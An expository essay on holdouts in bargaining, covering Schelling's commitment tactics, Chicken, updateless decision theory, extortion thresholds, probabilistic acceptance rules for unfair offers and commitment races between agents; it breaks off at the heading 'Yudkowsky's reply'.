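# Updateless and anti-extortion policies as a remedy for holdouts in bargaining

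## Why refusing to compromise can pay

In bargaining, a holdout is a party that refuses terms others regard as fair in order to get better ones. The last landowner along the route of a new railway can hold out, as can a small political party whose votes a coalition needs. Holding out works when the others would rather give in than lose the deal. One proposed remedy is for parties to adopt, before bargaining starts, a policy of never rewarding holdouts or threats. Supporters of updateless decision theory, an account of rational choice from 2009, argue that an ideally rational agent would keep to such a policy even when giving in looks better. If everyone expected everyone else to do so, holding out would seem to gain nothing. This is uncertain, however, because a holdout can also adopt a policy in advance.

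### Dividing 10 units

A bargaining problem arises when parties can gain by agreeing but want different agreements. To specify one, we need the outcomes they could agree on and the disagreement point, which is the outcome and each party's payoff if they don't agree. Suppose Anna and Ben can divide 10 units in any way they both accept, and each gets 0 if they fail to agree. Each cares only about his or her own units.

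Anna and Ben are both better off with any split that gives each of them something than with no deal. The economist Thomas Schelling (1956) concluded in *An Essay on Bargaining* that, whatever split they are about to settle on, at least one of them would have taken less, and the other knows it. If they are close to agreeing on 5–5, Ben would accept 4 rather than lose the deal, so Anna has a reason to press for 6. Anna would also accept 4, so Ben has the same reason to press for 6. Each concedes only because he or she expects the other not to, and that expectation depends on a guess about what the other expects.

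Now suppose Ben is certain that Anna will walk away from anything less than 8. He can get either 2 or 0, so he takes 2. Compared with an even split, Anna gains 3 units and Ben loses 3. The total is still 10, so Anna's refusal to compromise wastes nothing as long as Ben yields. By the same reasoning, he would take half a unit if he were certain that she would hold out for 9.5.

The weak point is Ben's certainty that Anna won't lower her demand. Anna also prefers 5 to 0, and even 2 to 0, so if Ben refused and she believed he meant it, her best move would be to lower it. She needs a way to ensure that she won't, and to let Ben see that she won't.

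### The advantage of tied hands

Schelling's answer was that she should give up some of her own freedom, because "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". He illustrated this with a house worth $20,000 to a buyer who would like to pay $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, and forfeits $5,000 if he pays more. At a price of $17,000, he would gain $3,000 on the house and lose $5,000 on the bet. Any price above $16,000 leaves him worse off than walking away, so he can truthfully tell the seller that $16,000 is his limit. Anna could do the same by staking 8 units on never accepting less than 8. Accepting 7 would then leave her at −1, so she would do better to refuse.

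The buyer's bet is a commitment, meaning a binding choice of future behaviour that others can know of before they act. If the seller never learns of the bet, the buyer gives up his flexibility and gains nothing. If the seller can pay the third party a modest sum to release the buyer, the bet isn't binding, and the third party simply joins the bargaining. Schelling found more durable commitments in ordinary politics. Union officials who want $2 an hour and expect an offer of $1.60 may stir up their members until the officials would lose their own positions by settling for less than $2. A government whose legislature has fixed its negotiating position by law, and will not meet again in time to change it, has a firmer position than one free to strike the best deal it can.

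He also asked what would happen if commitment cost nothing, in a culture where everyone treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. If each side knows the other's true limit, the first firm offer wins, because the other side can only take it or leave it and prefers to take it. If the two bargain by letter, though, each may sign a binding demand before the other's arrives. Then there is no sale, although both wanted one. (The scramble to bind oneself first has since acquired a name, the commitment race.)

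In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalled that he came up with the idea in graduate school while reading reviews of a book on game theory, then saw it in practice during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations. Game theorists adopted the idea from him. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, quotes John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, two founders of modern game theory, as crediting Schelling with first pointing out how much depends on whether players can make firm commitments.

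### Chicken

Rationality alone does not settle who gives way. We can see why by reducing the example to two options for each party, insisting on 8 or yielding. If both yield, they split evenly. If only one yields, that party gets 2. In each cell below, Anna's payoff comes first.

| | Ben yields | Ben insists |
|---|---|---|
| **Anna yields** | 5, 5 | 2, 8 |
| **Anna insists** | 8, 2 | 0, 0 |

Game theorists call a game with this ordering of payoffs Chicken, after the contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. In Schelling's version, two dynamite trucks meet on a road wide enough for one.

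The usual test of rational play is whether the players' strategies form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can do better by changing only their own strategy. Chicken has two such equilibria in which neither player randomizes. In one, Anna insists and Ben yields. Ben would drop from 2 to 0 if he insisted, and Anna would drop from 8 to 5 if she yielded. In the other, the roles are reversed. The even split in the top left cell is not an equilibrium, because a player who expects the other to yield does better by insisting.

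So Anna prefers one equilibrium and Ben prefers the other, and both players are rational in each. Ben's rational choice is to yield if Anna will insist and to insist if she will yield. But he can't work out which she will do from rationality alone, and Anna has the same problem predicting him.

In a third equilibrium, each player insists with probability 3/5. If Ben does so, Anna expects 8 × 2/5 = 3.2 from insisting and 2 × 3/5 + 5 × 2/5 = 3.2 from yielding, so she has no reason to favour either. This equilibrium treats the players alike, but 36% of the time both insist and get nothing, and each expects 3.2 rather than the 5 from an even split. In a similar game that Myerson analyses, two players each decide whether to claim an asset worth 99, and each loses 1 if both claim it. In the symmetric equilibrium, each claims with probability 99% and has an expected payoff of zero.

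Myerson explains why the standard defence of Nash equilibrium does not help here. If all the players believed a prediction that was not an equilibrium, at least one of them would have a reason to depart from it. This argument rules out non-equilibria but gives no way to choose among equilibria. To do that, people rely on whatever focuses their expectations on one of them, such as custom or a shared idea of justice. Harsanyi and Selten looked instead for a rule that would pick a single equilibrium from the payoffs alone. In a symmetric game like this one, any rule that ignores the players' names has to pick the equilibrium worth 3.2 to each player. Custom can do better if Anna and Ben may name any division they like, because an even split is then also an equilibrium, and an obvious one to expect. But they have to share the custom, and parties may sincerely disagree about what a fair share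 is.

### Choosing a policy before observing anything

Ben has so far decided case by case. He sees that Anna insists on 8, compares 2 with 0, and takes the 2. Under updateless decision theory, he would choose differently. Wei Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, asked readers to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, which receives all its memories and sensory data as input and has to return an output. Dai proposed that the algorithm should consider what would follow from each output it could return on that input, including the effects everywhere else that something computes the same function, such as in a predictor's model of the agent. It then returns the output with the highest expected utility. Unlike an ordinary Bayesian reasoner, it never explicitly revises its probabilities in light of the input.

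In the later and simpler version that McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, sets out, the algorithm does its calculating before any input arrives. For every possible mapping *f* from inputs to outputs it computes

$$EU(f) = \sum_{E} M(f,E)\,U(E)$$

where *U(E)* is the utility of a possible history *E*, and *M(f,E)* is the weight the algorithm gives to that history on the supposition that it implements *f*. It picks the mapping *f\** with the highest value and afterwards, on receiving any input *X*, returns *f\*(X)*. An updateless policy is thus a rule from observations to actions that an agent chooses by its expected value before making the observations, and follows after making them. The agent does not ignore what it learns, since *f\** may prescribe quite different actions for different inputs. What it declines to do is reopen the choice of *f\** once it knows which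 input it got.

Parfit's hitchhiker is the standard case in which this matters. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, give, an agent is dying in the desert, and a driver offers a ride to the city in return for $1,000 on arrival. The driver cannot enforce payment but detects lies with 99% accuracy. Being left behind is as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000. An agent who decides case by case reaches the city, sees that the ride is over and that paying can bring no further benefit, and keeps the money. An agent clever enough to foresee this cannot honestly promise to pay, and so the driver most likely leaves that agent in the desert. If the driver's errors are equally common in both directions, the two policies compare as follows:

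- Pay on arrival: 0.99 × (−$1,000) + 0.01 × (−$1,000,000) = −$10,990.
- Do not pay: 0.99 × (−$1,000,000) + 0.01 × $0 = −$990,000.

The updateless agent picks the first policy and, once in the city, pays.

Many philosophers think paying is irrational. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Wolfgang Schwarz discusses a puzzle with the same structure and argues that the agents who end up rich have still chosen irrationally, because at the moment of choice they turn down a certain $1,000. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* suggests that we can avoid this dispute by reading the theory as advice about what to commit to, since everyone agrees that an agent should bind itself in advance if it can. Critics can then keep their definition of "rational". This weaker reading is enough for bargaining, because what matters to Ben is whether a policy leaves him with more units.

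Refusing to compromise is sometimes the better policy because it can deter threats. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, describe a researcher who can predict perfectly what a trading program will do. The researcher has written a virus that will cost both of them at least $150 million unless the program pays the researcher $100 million, but will release it only when sure of payment. Once the virus is out, paying costs less than refusing, so a program that decides case by case pays. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus. A program with a policy of refusal never receives the demand. Soares and Fallenstein trace this way of choosing to Dai and, before him, to the philosopher David Gauthier, and they use the word "updateless" for any decision theory that selects policies before updating on observations. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised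 Causal Graphs* (2023) likewise separates being updateless from how an agent works out the consequences of its choices.

Ben's position resembles the program's, provided that Anna demands 8 only because she predicts that he will take 2. In that case, a policy of turning down 2 removes her reason for the demand. If she would demand 8 whatever his policy was, the same policy loses him 2 units and gains him nothing.

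### Parties who can predict each other

Ordinary people can't easily check the condition, or much else about each other. Ben can bluff, Anna can misjudge him, and nobody believes a commitment unless something backs it, such as a bet or an angry union. Refusal to compromise becomes an acute problem among idealized parties who can work out each other's conclusions, and one well-known proposal for the goals of a future AI involves similar parties.

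In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a very powerful AI should take its initial direction from what humankind would want if people knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were and had grown up farther together. The AI would act where these extrapolated wishes cohered strongly enough, and they would cohere less as more of the extrapolated people actively disagreed.

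Yudkowsky defines coherence as a measure of agreement, without mentioning bargaining, but two features of the definition leave room for a holdout. First, the phrase about growing up together means that the AI has to extrapolate how people would interact, including how they would bargain, and not only what each would conclude alone. Second, coherence is not a majority vote, so a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might counter a weak, confused one held by 60%. Yudkowsky also wanted coherence to be easier to counter than to create. A determined minority could therefore block a good deal, and this power to block gives a holdout leverage. How much leverage would depend on what the AI does when wishes fail to cohere, since that outcome serves as the disagreement point.

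Suppose Anna and Ben are extrapolated selves, and each knows enough about the other to foresee what the other would conclude. If Ben's reasoning ends in "2 is better than 0", Anna can work that out without testing his resolve or guessing his limit, and ask for 8. Soares and Fallenstein note that such cases generally don't require perfect foresight; a prediction that is right 90% of the time can be enough to make acting on it worthwhile. Ben's willingness to compromise then loses him 3 units before either of them makes an offer.

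## Policies that refuse unfair demands, always or with a set probability

Ben loses those 3 units because Anna can foresee that he will give in. The simplest remedy is strict refusal, a policy of never giving in to a threat and never accepting less than a fair share. This works well against some threats, but against a holdout the parties can lose everything they might have gained. Some supporters of updateless policies therefore prefer to refuse unfair demands only part of the time.

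### When a threat pays

Suppose Anna and Ben each own $10,000, and Anna has a button that destroys all of Ben's money at a cost of $500 to herself. She says she will press it unless he pays her $1,000. (The example, though not the names, comes from *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on the conditions under which extortion works.) If Ben yields, Anna gains *G* = $1,000. If he refuses and she carries out the threat, she loses *C* = $500. When he yields with probability *p*, making the threat is worth

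$$pG - (1-p)C$$

to her. This is positive only if

$$p > \frac{C}{G+C}$$

Here the threshold is 500/1,500, or one third, so Ben doesn't have to refuse every time. If Anna knows that he yields less than a third of the time, she does better to leave him alone.

Ben can also raise the threshold by making Anna's threat more costly to carry out. Suppose he has his own button, which destroys $2,000 of Anna's money and $1,000 of his. If he is sure to press it once she has pressed hers, *C* rises to $2,500 and the threshold to about 71%. But pressing it hurts him too, so Anna has to believe that he would.

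All this assumes that Anna knows Ben's own policy. If she knows only that some people refuse, then *p* is the share of people who yield, and she gains by threatening everyone as long as that share is above a third. Refusers then bear the harm of refusing, while the deterrence they create mostly protects other people. *Factors of extortion scenarios* compares precautions against extortion to a public good for a similar reason, since nearly everyone benefits from them and each person would like the others to take them.

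Suppose a target faces a demand of 100, backed by a harm of 1,000, and that a target who yields always receives the threat and so loses 100. A target who refuses receives it only from threateners who ignore the target's policy, and those threateners carry it out. If they make up a fraction *q* of all threateners, refusing loses 1,000 × *q* on average, so it is better than yielding only if *q* is below 10%.

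In general, the cutoff is the demand divided by the harm, which is also 10% in the button example. If the harm were 100,000 and the demand still 100, refusing would be no better than yielding if just one threatener in a thousand were stubborn. The true cost of yielding may exceed the demand, because other people learn from a payment that threats against this target work. If a payment of 100 led to two more like it, yielding would cost 300, and the cutoff in the button example would rise to 30%.

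For strict refusal to protect Ben, then, threateners have to know his policy before they act. This is one reason for a government to announce publicly that it never pays ransoms to terrorists. The announcement also makes paying more costly, since the government would lose credibility. Threateners also have to respond to the policy, which someone who has already bound herself may not do. Finally, carrying out the threat has to cost them something. A bank that profits from repossessing a house will repossess it whatever the borrower's policy is, and a borrower who ignores its warning just loses the house. (Whether such a warning counts as a threat at all is a separate problem.)

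### The cost of refusing a holdout

When Anna holds out for 6 of the 10 units, Ben loses the deal if he refuses. He loses nothing by having a policy of refusing any share below 5 if the policy deters her. If she demands 6 anyway, his refusal destroys all 10 units, including the 4 he could have had.

Accepting 4 leaves Ben 1 unit worse off than an even split, while refusing it leaves him 5 worse off. If everyone would demand 6 from a person who accepts it, strict refusal is better only when fewer than 20% of proposers would demand 6 from a person who refuses it. Against a demand for 9, the cutoff is 80%, because accepting 1 unit is nearly as bad as getting nothing. Strict refusal is hardest to justify against demands that are only slightly unfair.

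Those are also the demands that someone might make in good faith. A proposer who thinks that 6 is fair isn't trying to exploit anyone, and may not lower the demand just because Ben disagrees. Two people can each base their demand on a principle, with neither obviously lying. Suppose they earn 12 units together, and one puts in 3 units of effort and the other 1. The harder worker may argue for splitting the 12 in proportion to effort, which gives 9 and 3. The other may argue for splitting the net gain of 8 equally, which gives 7 and 5 before subtracting effort.

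Economists study take-it-or-leave-it offers with the Ultimatum Game, in which one person proposes a division of $10 and the other either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. Schelling's house buyer could make the seller this kind of offer once he had made his bet. In *Ultimatum Game*, Yudkowsky argues that it can't be rational to refuse every low offer. If it were, two people who put the responder's fair share at $5 and $4.99 would both get nothing.

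Real disagreements are often much larger than a cent. CORE Econ's *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas* describes experiments with two groups. In one group, made up of Kenyan farmers, almost half the responders rejected offers of 30%. No one in either group accepted an offer of zero, but the groups seemed to differ in their attitudes to fairness and in how willing they were to lose money to punish unfair behaviour.

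### Accepting just rarely enough

Strict refusal sets Ben's probability of yielding at zero, but any probability below *C*/(*G* + *C*) is low enough that the threatener expects to lose by making the threat. The acceptance rule therefore accepts an unfair demand with a probability above zero but low enough that the person making it does not expect to gain.

To derive it, let *f* be what Ben takes to be Anna's fair share, and let *d* be her demand. If he accepts, she gains *d* − *f* compared with the fair split. If he refuses, she gets nothing and so loses *f*. Putting these in place of *G* and *C* gives a threshold of

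$$\frac{f}{(d-f)+f} = \frac{f}{d}$$

So Ben should accept with probability just below *f*/*d*. At exactly *f*/*d*, Anna's demand is worth *d* × *f*/*d* = *f* to her on average, the same as the fair split. At any lower probability, she would do better to propose the fair split.

Suppose Ben thinks 5 is fair. If Anna offers him 4 and keeps 6, he accepts with a probability just under 5/6, and if she offers him 1 and keeps 9, just under 5/9. The table compares these limits with how often people accepted such offers in one set of results that Yudkowsky reports.

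| Offer to Ben | Anna keeps | Ben accepts just under | Ben gets on average, just under | People accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 83% | 3.33 | 79% |
| 3 | 7 | 71% | 2.14 | 45% |
| 2 | 8 | 63% | 1.25 | 27% |
| 1 | 9 | 56% | 0.56 | 20% |

People in these experiments already made low offers unprofitable, and they rejected them much more often than the rule requires. A proposer who offered $1 had a 20% chance of keeping $9, for an average of $1.80, while the rule would have left the proposer an average of just under $5.

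Other acceptance rules also make an even split the best offer. For example, Ben could accept with a probability equal to the fraction he is offered. He would then accept an offer of 4 only 40% of the time and an offer of 1 only 10% of the time. The earlier rule is the most lenient one that still removes the gain from an unfair demand.

If Anna would get something other than zero after a refusal, the calculation has to include it. Writing *z* for that payoff, the limit becomes

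$$\frac{f-z}{d-z}$$

In one game of Chicken, each driver loses 100 in a crash. If only one driver swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other gains 5, and if both swerve, each gets 0. Tossing a fair coin to decide who swerves would give each driver 2 on average, which can serve as the fair payoff. Anna instead commits to driving straight, aiming for 5. Ben can keep her average payoff from exceeding 2 by swerving with a probability of at most (2 + 100)/(5 + 100), or about 97%. If he swerves 97% of the time, she gets 1.85 on average and he gets about −4. He would get −1 if he always swerved and −100 if he never did.

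The worse a crash is for Anna, the more often Ben can yield, because a smaller chance of a crash is enough to deter her. In the milder game of Chicken from the previous section, Anna demands 8, a fair share is 5 and a crash leaves both with nothing, so Ben can yield at most 5/8 of the time.

How far below the limit should Ben go? Yudkowsky suggested accepting an offer of *q* dollars with probability

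$$\left(\frac{5}{10-q}\right)^{1.01}$$

The exponent lowers the probability very slightly, and by more for worse offers. The proposer's expected gain falls from $5 for an even split to about $4.97 for a demand of $9. This wastes little, but it also gives the proposer very little reason to be fair. If Anna overestimates Ben's chance of accepting by a single percentage point, a demand for $9 looks 9 cents better than it is, which is enough to make it look better than the even split. Commenters on *Probabilistic Negotiation*, a post that recommends the rule for ordinary life, object that a fixed threshold would give proposers as much reason to offer half, and that a chance of acceptance may tempt optimists into low offers. They are right about incentives, since a proposer who makes an unfair demand loses much more under strict refusal. But the acceptance rule saves most of the surplus when someone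 makes an unfair demand anyway.

A small margin is especially risky when some responders accept low offers more often than others. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, most people accept an offer of $3 with 70% probability, which makes it worth $4.90 to the proposer. A few "doves" accept it with 90% probability, which makes it worth $6.30. If the proposer can't tell them apart, offering $3 becomes profitable if more than 1 in 14 responders is a dove. The others then have to refuse more often to make up for the doves. Yudkowsky thinks this could explain why people are so harsh towards low offers.

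Like strict refusal, the rule works only if Ben keeps to his policy after he has seen the offer. If Anna expects him to roll again whenever the result is a refusal, the rule doesn't deter her. It also helps if she can check the roll. *Probabilistic Negotiation* gives a first-hand example from an employee who gave their boss a schedule before an annual review, with a 100% chance of staying after the top rating, 90% after an average one, 70% after a below-average one and 50% on a performance improvement plan. The rating was average, and the employee rolled a ten-sided die and stayed. The boss didn't watch the roll and declined an offer to make it verifiable. An unverified roll may be enough between colleagues who trust each other, but an adversary would want proof.

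### From a bargaining principle to a rule for threats

The acceptance rule developed from a simpler idea that did not involve randomness. In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, Yudkowsky (2013) imagined two agents who can read each other's source code and play four rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each gets 12 if they cooperate throughout and 8 if they defect throughout. One agent regards 12 each as fair, but the other will agree only to a deal that gives the first agent 9 and itself 14. Yudkowsky thought it obvious that the first agent should refuse, even though mutual defection would give it only 8. Otherwise, anyone who could read its code would offer it no more than 9.

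He then noticed that the agent could accept deals between these extremes. Suppose the other agent sincerely thinks that 11 for the first agent and 13 for itself would be fair. Accepting that split would reward it for skewing its idea of fairness, but the first agent could accept 10 for itself and 11 for the other without doing so, because the other agent would get less than the 12 it could have had. Yudkowsky's principle was to accept an unfair bargain only if both sides do worse than they would under a fair one. Each party could list such bargains in advance, starting from its own idea of fairness and making each one slightly worse for both sides than the last. They could then settle where their lists meet.

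A commenter on the post suggested that the first agent could instead accept 11 for itself and 13 for the other agent with 80% probability, and otherwise fall back on 8 each. The other agent would then expect 0.8 × 13 + 0.2 × 8 = 12, the same as from the fair deal. Someone objected that this was still exploitable, since the first agent does worse and the other doesn't. The reply was that the first agent could lower the probability slightly, which is the acceptance rule in outline. In 2017, *Cooperative Oracles* formally restated Yudkowsky's original principle for any number of players, giving each a "fair set" of outcomes in which that player does not feel exploited.

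The rule became better known through *planecrash*, a web novel that Yudkowsky wrote with a co-author. In one scene, children learn how to divide 12 sweets. If one child proposes to keep 7 and give the other 5, the other should accept slightly less than 6/7 of the time. For an 8 to 4 split, the other should accept slightly less than 6/8 of the time, with a bigger margin below that fraction. According to the passage, which *Probabilistic Negotiation* quotes with the numbers changed to divide 10, the refusals are there only so that nobody gains by distorting their own estimate of what is fair. They are not retaliation, since a child who proposes an unfair split may have made an honest mistake.

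Later supporters extended the rule from divisions to threats and commitments in general, including the game of Chicken with the damaging crash. They propose working out the fair outcome, trying to agree on it, and yielding to any other demand with a probability that leaves the other party slightly worse off on average than the fair outcome would. They use the same probability whether or not the other party has already committed to the demand. They argue that yielding more often to committed parties would encourage people to commit.

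None of this proves that ideally rational agents would follow the rule. Yudkowsky wrote in *Ultimatum Game* that nobody had formally derived a solution for two such agents. The rule also takes the fair outcome as given. Yudkowsky acknowledged in his 2013 post that there is no standard way to split utility evenly, because a party's utilities can be rescaled without changing its choices. Anna and Ben can measure their shares in units, but parties who want quite different things would first need some other account of what is fair.

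### When both parties think they deserve 6

The acceptance rule can waste surplus even when nobody is trying to exploit anyone. Suppose Anna and Ben each sincerely believe that their fair share is 6 of the 10 units. Anna demands 6. Ben thinks her fair share is 4, so he accepts with a probability just under 4/6. On average, she gets just under 4, he gets just under 2.67, and about a third of the surplus is wasted. The waste grows quickly as their views diverge. The rule would waste about 4% of the surplus if each claimed 5.1, and 75% if each claimed 8.

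Anna can't safely prevent this by always asking for what Ben considers fair. He would accept for certain if she asked for 4, but if she always deferred to him, he would gain by claiming that he deserved 6, or 9. She needs a policy that mirrors his. Yudkowsky suggests two ways to treat a responder who will accept nothing less than $9. The proposer can offer $5, or offer $9 half the time and $1 the other half. In the second case the responder gets $4.50 on average, and would have done better to accept $5. When both parties protect themselves like this, neither can remove the waste alone without becoming exploitable.

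Anna and Ben can reduce the waste together if they can agree on more than a single take-it-or-leave-it split. Under the 2013 principle, they could take just under 4 units each and throw the rest away. Neither would get more than the other thinks fair, and they would waste about a fifth of the surplus instead of a third.

In the discussion of the post, Stuart Armstrong proposed removing the margin, so that each party gets exactly what the other thinks it deserves. In the example, that would give them 4 each. Armstrong's version is never worse for either party than Yudkowsky's. But Anna's idea of fairness would then determine only Ben's share, so she could lower it without reducing her own, out of spite or to make him concede something else. With a small penalty on both sides, lowering his share would also lower hers.

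Some waste may be unavoidable. Armstrong proved that any bargaining solution that always reaches the Pareto boundary, the set of outcomes where neither party can gain unless the other loses, gives someone a reason to lie about their utility function. In that setting, this corresponds to lying about what is fair. Yudkowsky devised his approach in response, aiming to remove the reason to lie while staying as close to the boundary as he could.

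He also argued that the rule would help people converge. Nobody gains by setting their own fair share higher or lower than others do, so everyone would naturally aim for a shared idea of fairness. This responds well to the worry that people will exaggerate, but it helps less when people sincerely disagree, because the rule offers no way to settle whose view is right.

### Second offers

So far, Anna has made only one offer and Ben's answer has ended the bargaining, but most bargaining continues after a refusal. If Ben applies the acceptance rule separately to each offer, Anna can start by asking for 9 units, leaving him 1. If he refuses, she can ask for 8, then 7, then 6, and finally 5. With acceptance probabilities close to 5/9, 5/8, 5/7 and 5/6, she gets about 8.3 units on average and he gets about 1.7.

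Ben could try to fix this by accepting only an even split once he has refused an unfair offer, but Anna still gains by making an unfair offer first. She proposes 9 to 1, which he accepts about half the time. When he refuses, she proposes 5 to 5 and he accepts. She averages 7 units and he averages 3.

Ben set his probability as though a refusal would leave Anna with nothing, but it leaves her with 5. With *z* = 5, *f* = 5 and *d* = 9, the earlier formula gives a limit of (5 − 5)/(9 − 5), which is zero. If she can always fall back on the fair split, he has to refuse every unfair opening offer. In his 2013 post, Yudkowsky similarly warns about outside options, noting that selling someone fewer paperclips on worse terms is no deterrent if the buyer can get the rest next door.

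Supporters of the rule therefore recommend applying it only to the final offer. Ben should turn down every opening offer, explain his policy, and make counteroffers until Anna reaches a final offer. He should then roll the die, and if the result is a refusal, Anna must not be able to make another offer.

This works if Ben can tell which offer is final. But people sometimes have good reasons to return with a better offer. Anna may have tried her alternative and found it worse than she had hoped, or either of them may have learned something about the value of the goods. Ben loses deals that would have benefited both if he never reopens a negotiation, but if he sometimes does, Anna can present an ordinary bargaining tactic as new information. The critic who raised this problem knew of no policy that allows honest second offers without also rewarding tactical ones, and nobody in the discussion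 found one.

Repeated offers are less of a problem when delay is costly. *The Ultimatum Game* describes a haggling version in which the players take turns to propose and the amount to divide shrinks by $2 after every rejection. Suppose they start with $100. When only $2 remains, the proposer can keep it all, since the responder will get nothing by refusing. One round earlier, with $4 left, the other player proposes and has to offer $2, keeping $2. Each earlier round adds another $2, which goes to whoever proposes in that round, so by the first of the 50 rounds each player's total has reached $50. The first proposer therefore offers an even split and the responder accepts, though neither needs an idea of fairness. This argument assumes that both players decide case by case. If one of them could commit to refusing anything below $80, the other would do better to concede at once than to let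 the pot shrink.

### Payoffs that Ben doesn't know

To calculate *f*/*d*, Ben has to know what Anna gains if he yields and what she loses if he doesn't. In the game of Chicken, he could yield 97% of the time because he knew that she would lose 100 in a crash. If she lost nothing in a crash, the limit would be 2/5, or 40%. If he knows only that her loss is between 0 and 100, he has to use the 40% limit to be certain of deterring her. He then refuses to yield 60% of the time, each time risking a crash in which he still loses 100.

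Supporters advise Ben to be as cautious as his uncertainty requires. If he knows something about Anna's payoffs, he should yield with a probability low enough to be sure that she can't gain from the threat. If he knows nothing about them, he should refuse outright. This prevents Anna from exploiting him, but it brings back most of the losses from strict refusal in the cases where he understands her least. It also gives Anna a reason to exaggerate how badly a clash would hurt her, because Ben would then yield more often.

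Critics point out that refusing to give in whenever we don't know the other side's payoffs can't be right in general. A driver who sees a boulder rolling towards the car, for example, should swerve. Supporters agree, but distinguish natural obstacles from those someone created to make us give in. Yudkowsky writes that we shouldn't reject the "offer" of a field that produces an unfair amount of grain. But when facing a robot built to accept nothing less than $9, he would offer $9 at most 55% of the time, since otherwise people would build more such robots.

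People in experiments seem to make a similar distinction, accepting $2 out of $10 far more often when they know that the rules prevented the proposer from offering more. So Ben's answer should depend on whether anyone chose the demand expecting that he might yield. If he can't tell, anyone who can make a deliberate demand look like one nobody chose has an advantage over him.

### Learning what is fair

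The children in *planecrash* expect to refuse fewer offers over time, as they come to share an idea of what is fair. This would reduce the waste from honest disagreement. But they would have to revise their ideas of fairness in response to refusals, and someone could take advantage of that. If Ben moves towards Anna's view whenever she turns him down, she can gain by holding an extreme view and waiting. She may lose some units from the refusals now, but if they move his idea of her fair share from 5 to 7, she gains 2 units in every later deal.

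One reply is that Ben should revise his view only in response to reasons. The children play together many times, know that the others are following the same rule, and have facts to learn, such as how hard each of them worked. A refusal may be evidence that Ben has underestimated Anna's effort, so it makes sense for him to take it into account. Supporters of the rule say that with a stranger whose motives he can't check, he probably shouldn't revise his view at all, and certainly not towards a split that favours one side for no reason.

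The critic who raised the problem had already pointed out that standing firm can be wasteful. When two people divide a sum of money, reasonable ideas of fairness are fairly close together, so the rule wastes little. When they bargain over many things that they value differently, these ideas could differ much more. If neither person revised their idea of fairness, the rule might then waste almost as much as strict refusal. Ben would have to judge whether Anna is refusing because he overlooked something about what is fair, or only because she wants a larger share.

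## Why the holdout can commit by the same reasoning

Ben's policies so far have worked by changing what Anna expects to gain. He fixes his response in advance, she works out that an unfair demand won't benefit her, and she drops it. This fails if she has already fixed her demand, and she has the same reason to commit in advance as he does.

### Chicken between policies

Suppose that before they bargain, Anna and Ben each decide whether to adapt to the other's policy. Ben can refuse any share below 5 whatever Anna's policy is, or he can learn her policy and choose the best response to it. Anna can insist on 8 whatever Ben's policy is, or she can adapt to him. If both adapt, they haggle, and Anna gets 6 because she is better at haggling. Anna's payoff comes first in each cell.

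| | Ben adapts | Ben refuses less than 5 |
|---|---|---|
| **Anna adapts** | 6, 4 | 5, 5 |
| **Anna insists on 8** | 8, 2 | 0, 0 |

This is Chicken again, with uneven payoffs. If Anna adapts, Ben gains 1 unit by refusing less than 5. If she insists, he does better by adapting and taking 2. Anna gains 2 units by insisting if Ben adapts, and loses 5 if he doesn't. In both pure-strategy equilibria, one party adapts and the other doesn't. Ben's only advantage is that he is asking for half. But Anna may sincerely think 8 is fair, in which case each sees their own policy as a defence against exploitation.

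The philosopher Derek Parfit described this trap in 1984. Among people who can't hide their dispositions and always do what is best for themselves, anyone can gain by becoming a "threat-fulfiller", who carries out threats whatever the consequences. Parfit's remedy was to become a "threat-ignorer", who always ignores threats. In his example, two people share a desert island, and one makes the other work by threatening to blow up the island. The victim escapes by becoming a threat-ignorer, but only because the bomb's owner had neglected to threaten to ignore any such change.

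The acceptance rule reduces the losses from a clash but doesn't remove the problem. Anna does almost as well by insisting as by adapting, so even a small chance that Ben will adapt makes insisting worthwhile. She can also apply his method to his standard of fairness, by finding out what he treats as her fair share and refusing to deal more often the further it is from her own figure. He would then gain by adopting her figure, just as his rule was meant to make her adopt his.

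### Commitment races

If the party that doesn't adapt gets the better deal, each party wants to settle its policy before the other does. The usual account of a commitment race starts with agents who choose purely by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. Such an agent will threaten anyone who is likely to give in, and give in to any credible threat. When two such agents meet, the one that commits first can largely control what the other does.

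Anna chooses "first" if Ben learns or works out her choice before settling his own, regardless of which of them chooses earlier in time. This can happen even between two extrapolated selves who never exchange a message, because one may predict the other's conclusion while reaching its own. Ben can therefore lose units just by thinking about Anna. Once he has predicted that she will insist, his best response is to take 2, and if she foresaw his prediction, she has a reason to insist. He would have done better to bind himself before thinking about her at all.

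Anna has the same incentive, so both are tempted to commit while they know very little. Both would prefer to think longer and commit later, but neither wants to be the only one who waits. Adopting an updateless policy is an extreme case of early commitment, since it amounts to making a great many commitments at once.

Early commitments can clash even if both parties only want to protect themselves. Suppose two AI systems, Anna and Ben, each resolve to punish anyone who bullies them. Ben counts a demand as bullying if it exceeds the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two parties' gains. Anna uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have got. The two solutions often differ. If there are 10 units to divide but Ben has no use for more than 5, the Nash solution gives them 5 each, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution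 gives Anna 6.67 and Ben 3.33. If Ben won't accept less than 5 and Anna won't accept less than 6.67, they need 11.67 units between them, so each sees the other as the bully and neither can back down.

Ben could try to escape by refusing to learn whether Anna has committed. In Chicken, a driver who wears a blindfold can't see that the other has thrown away the steering wheel, so throwing it away gains nothing. If both drivers wear blindfolds and know it, neither has a reason to throw away the wheel. But a blindfold is also a kind of commitment, because Ben is binding himself to act on what he already believes, hoping Anna will notice and adjust. If she is blindfolded too, each is relying on a guess about the other.

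### Yudkowsky's reply

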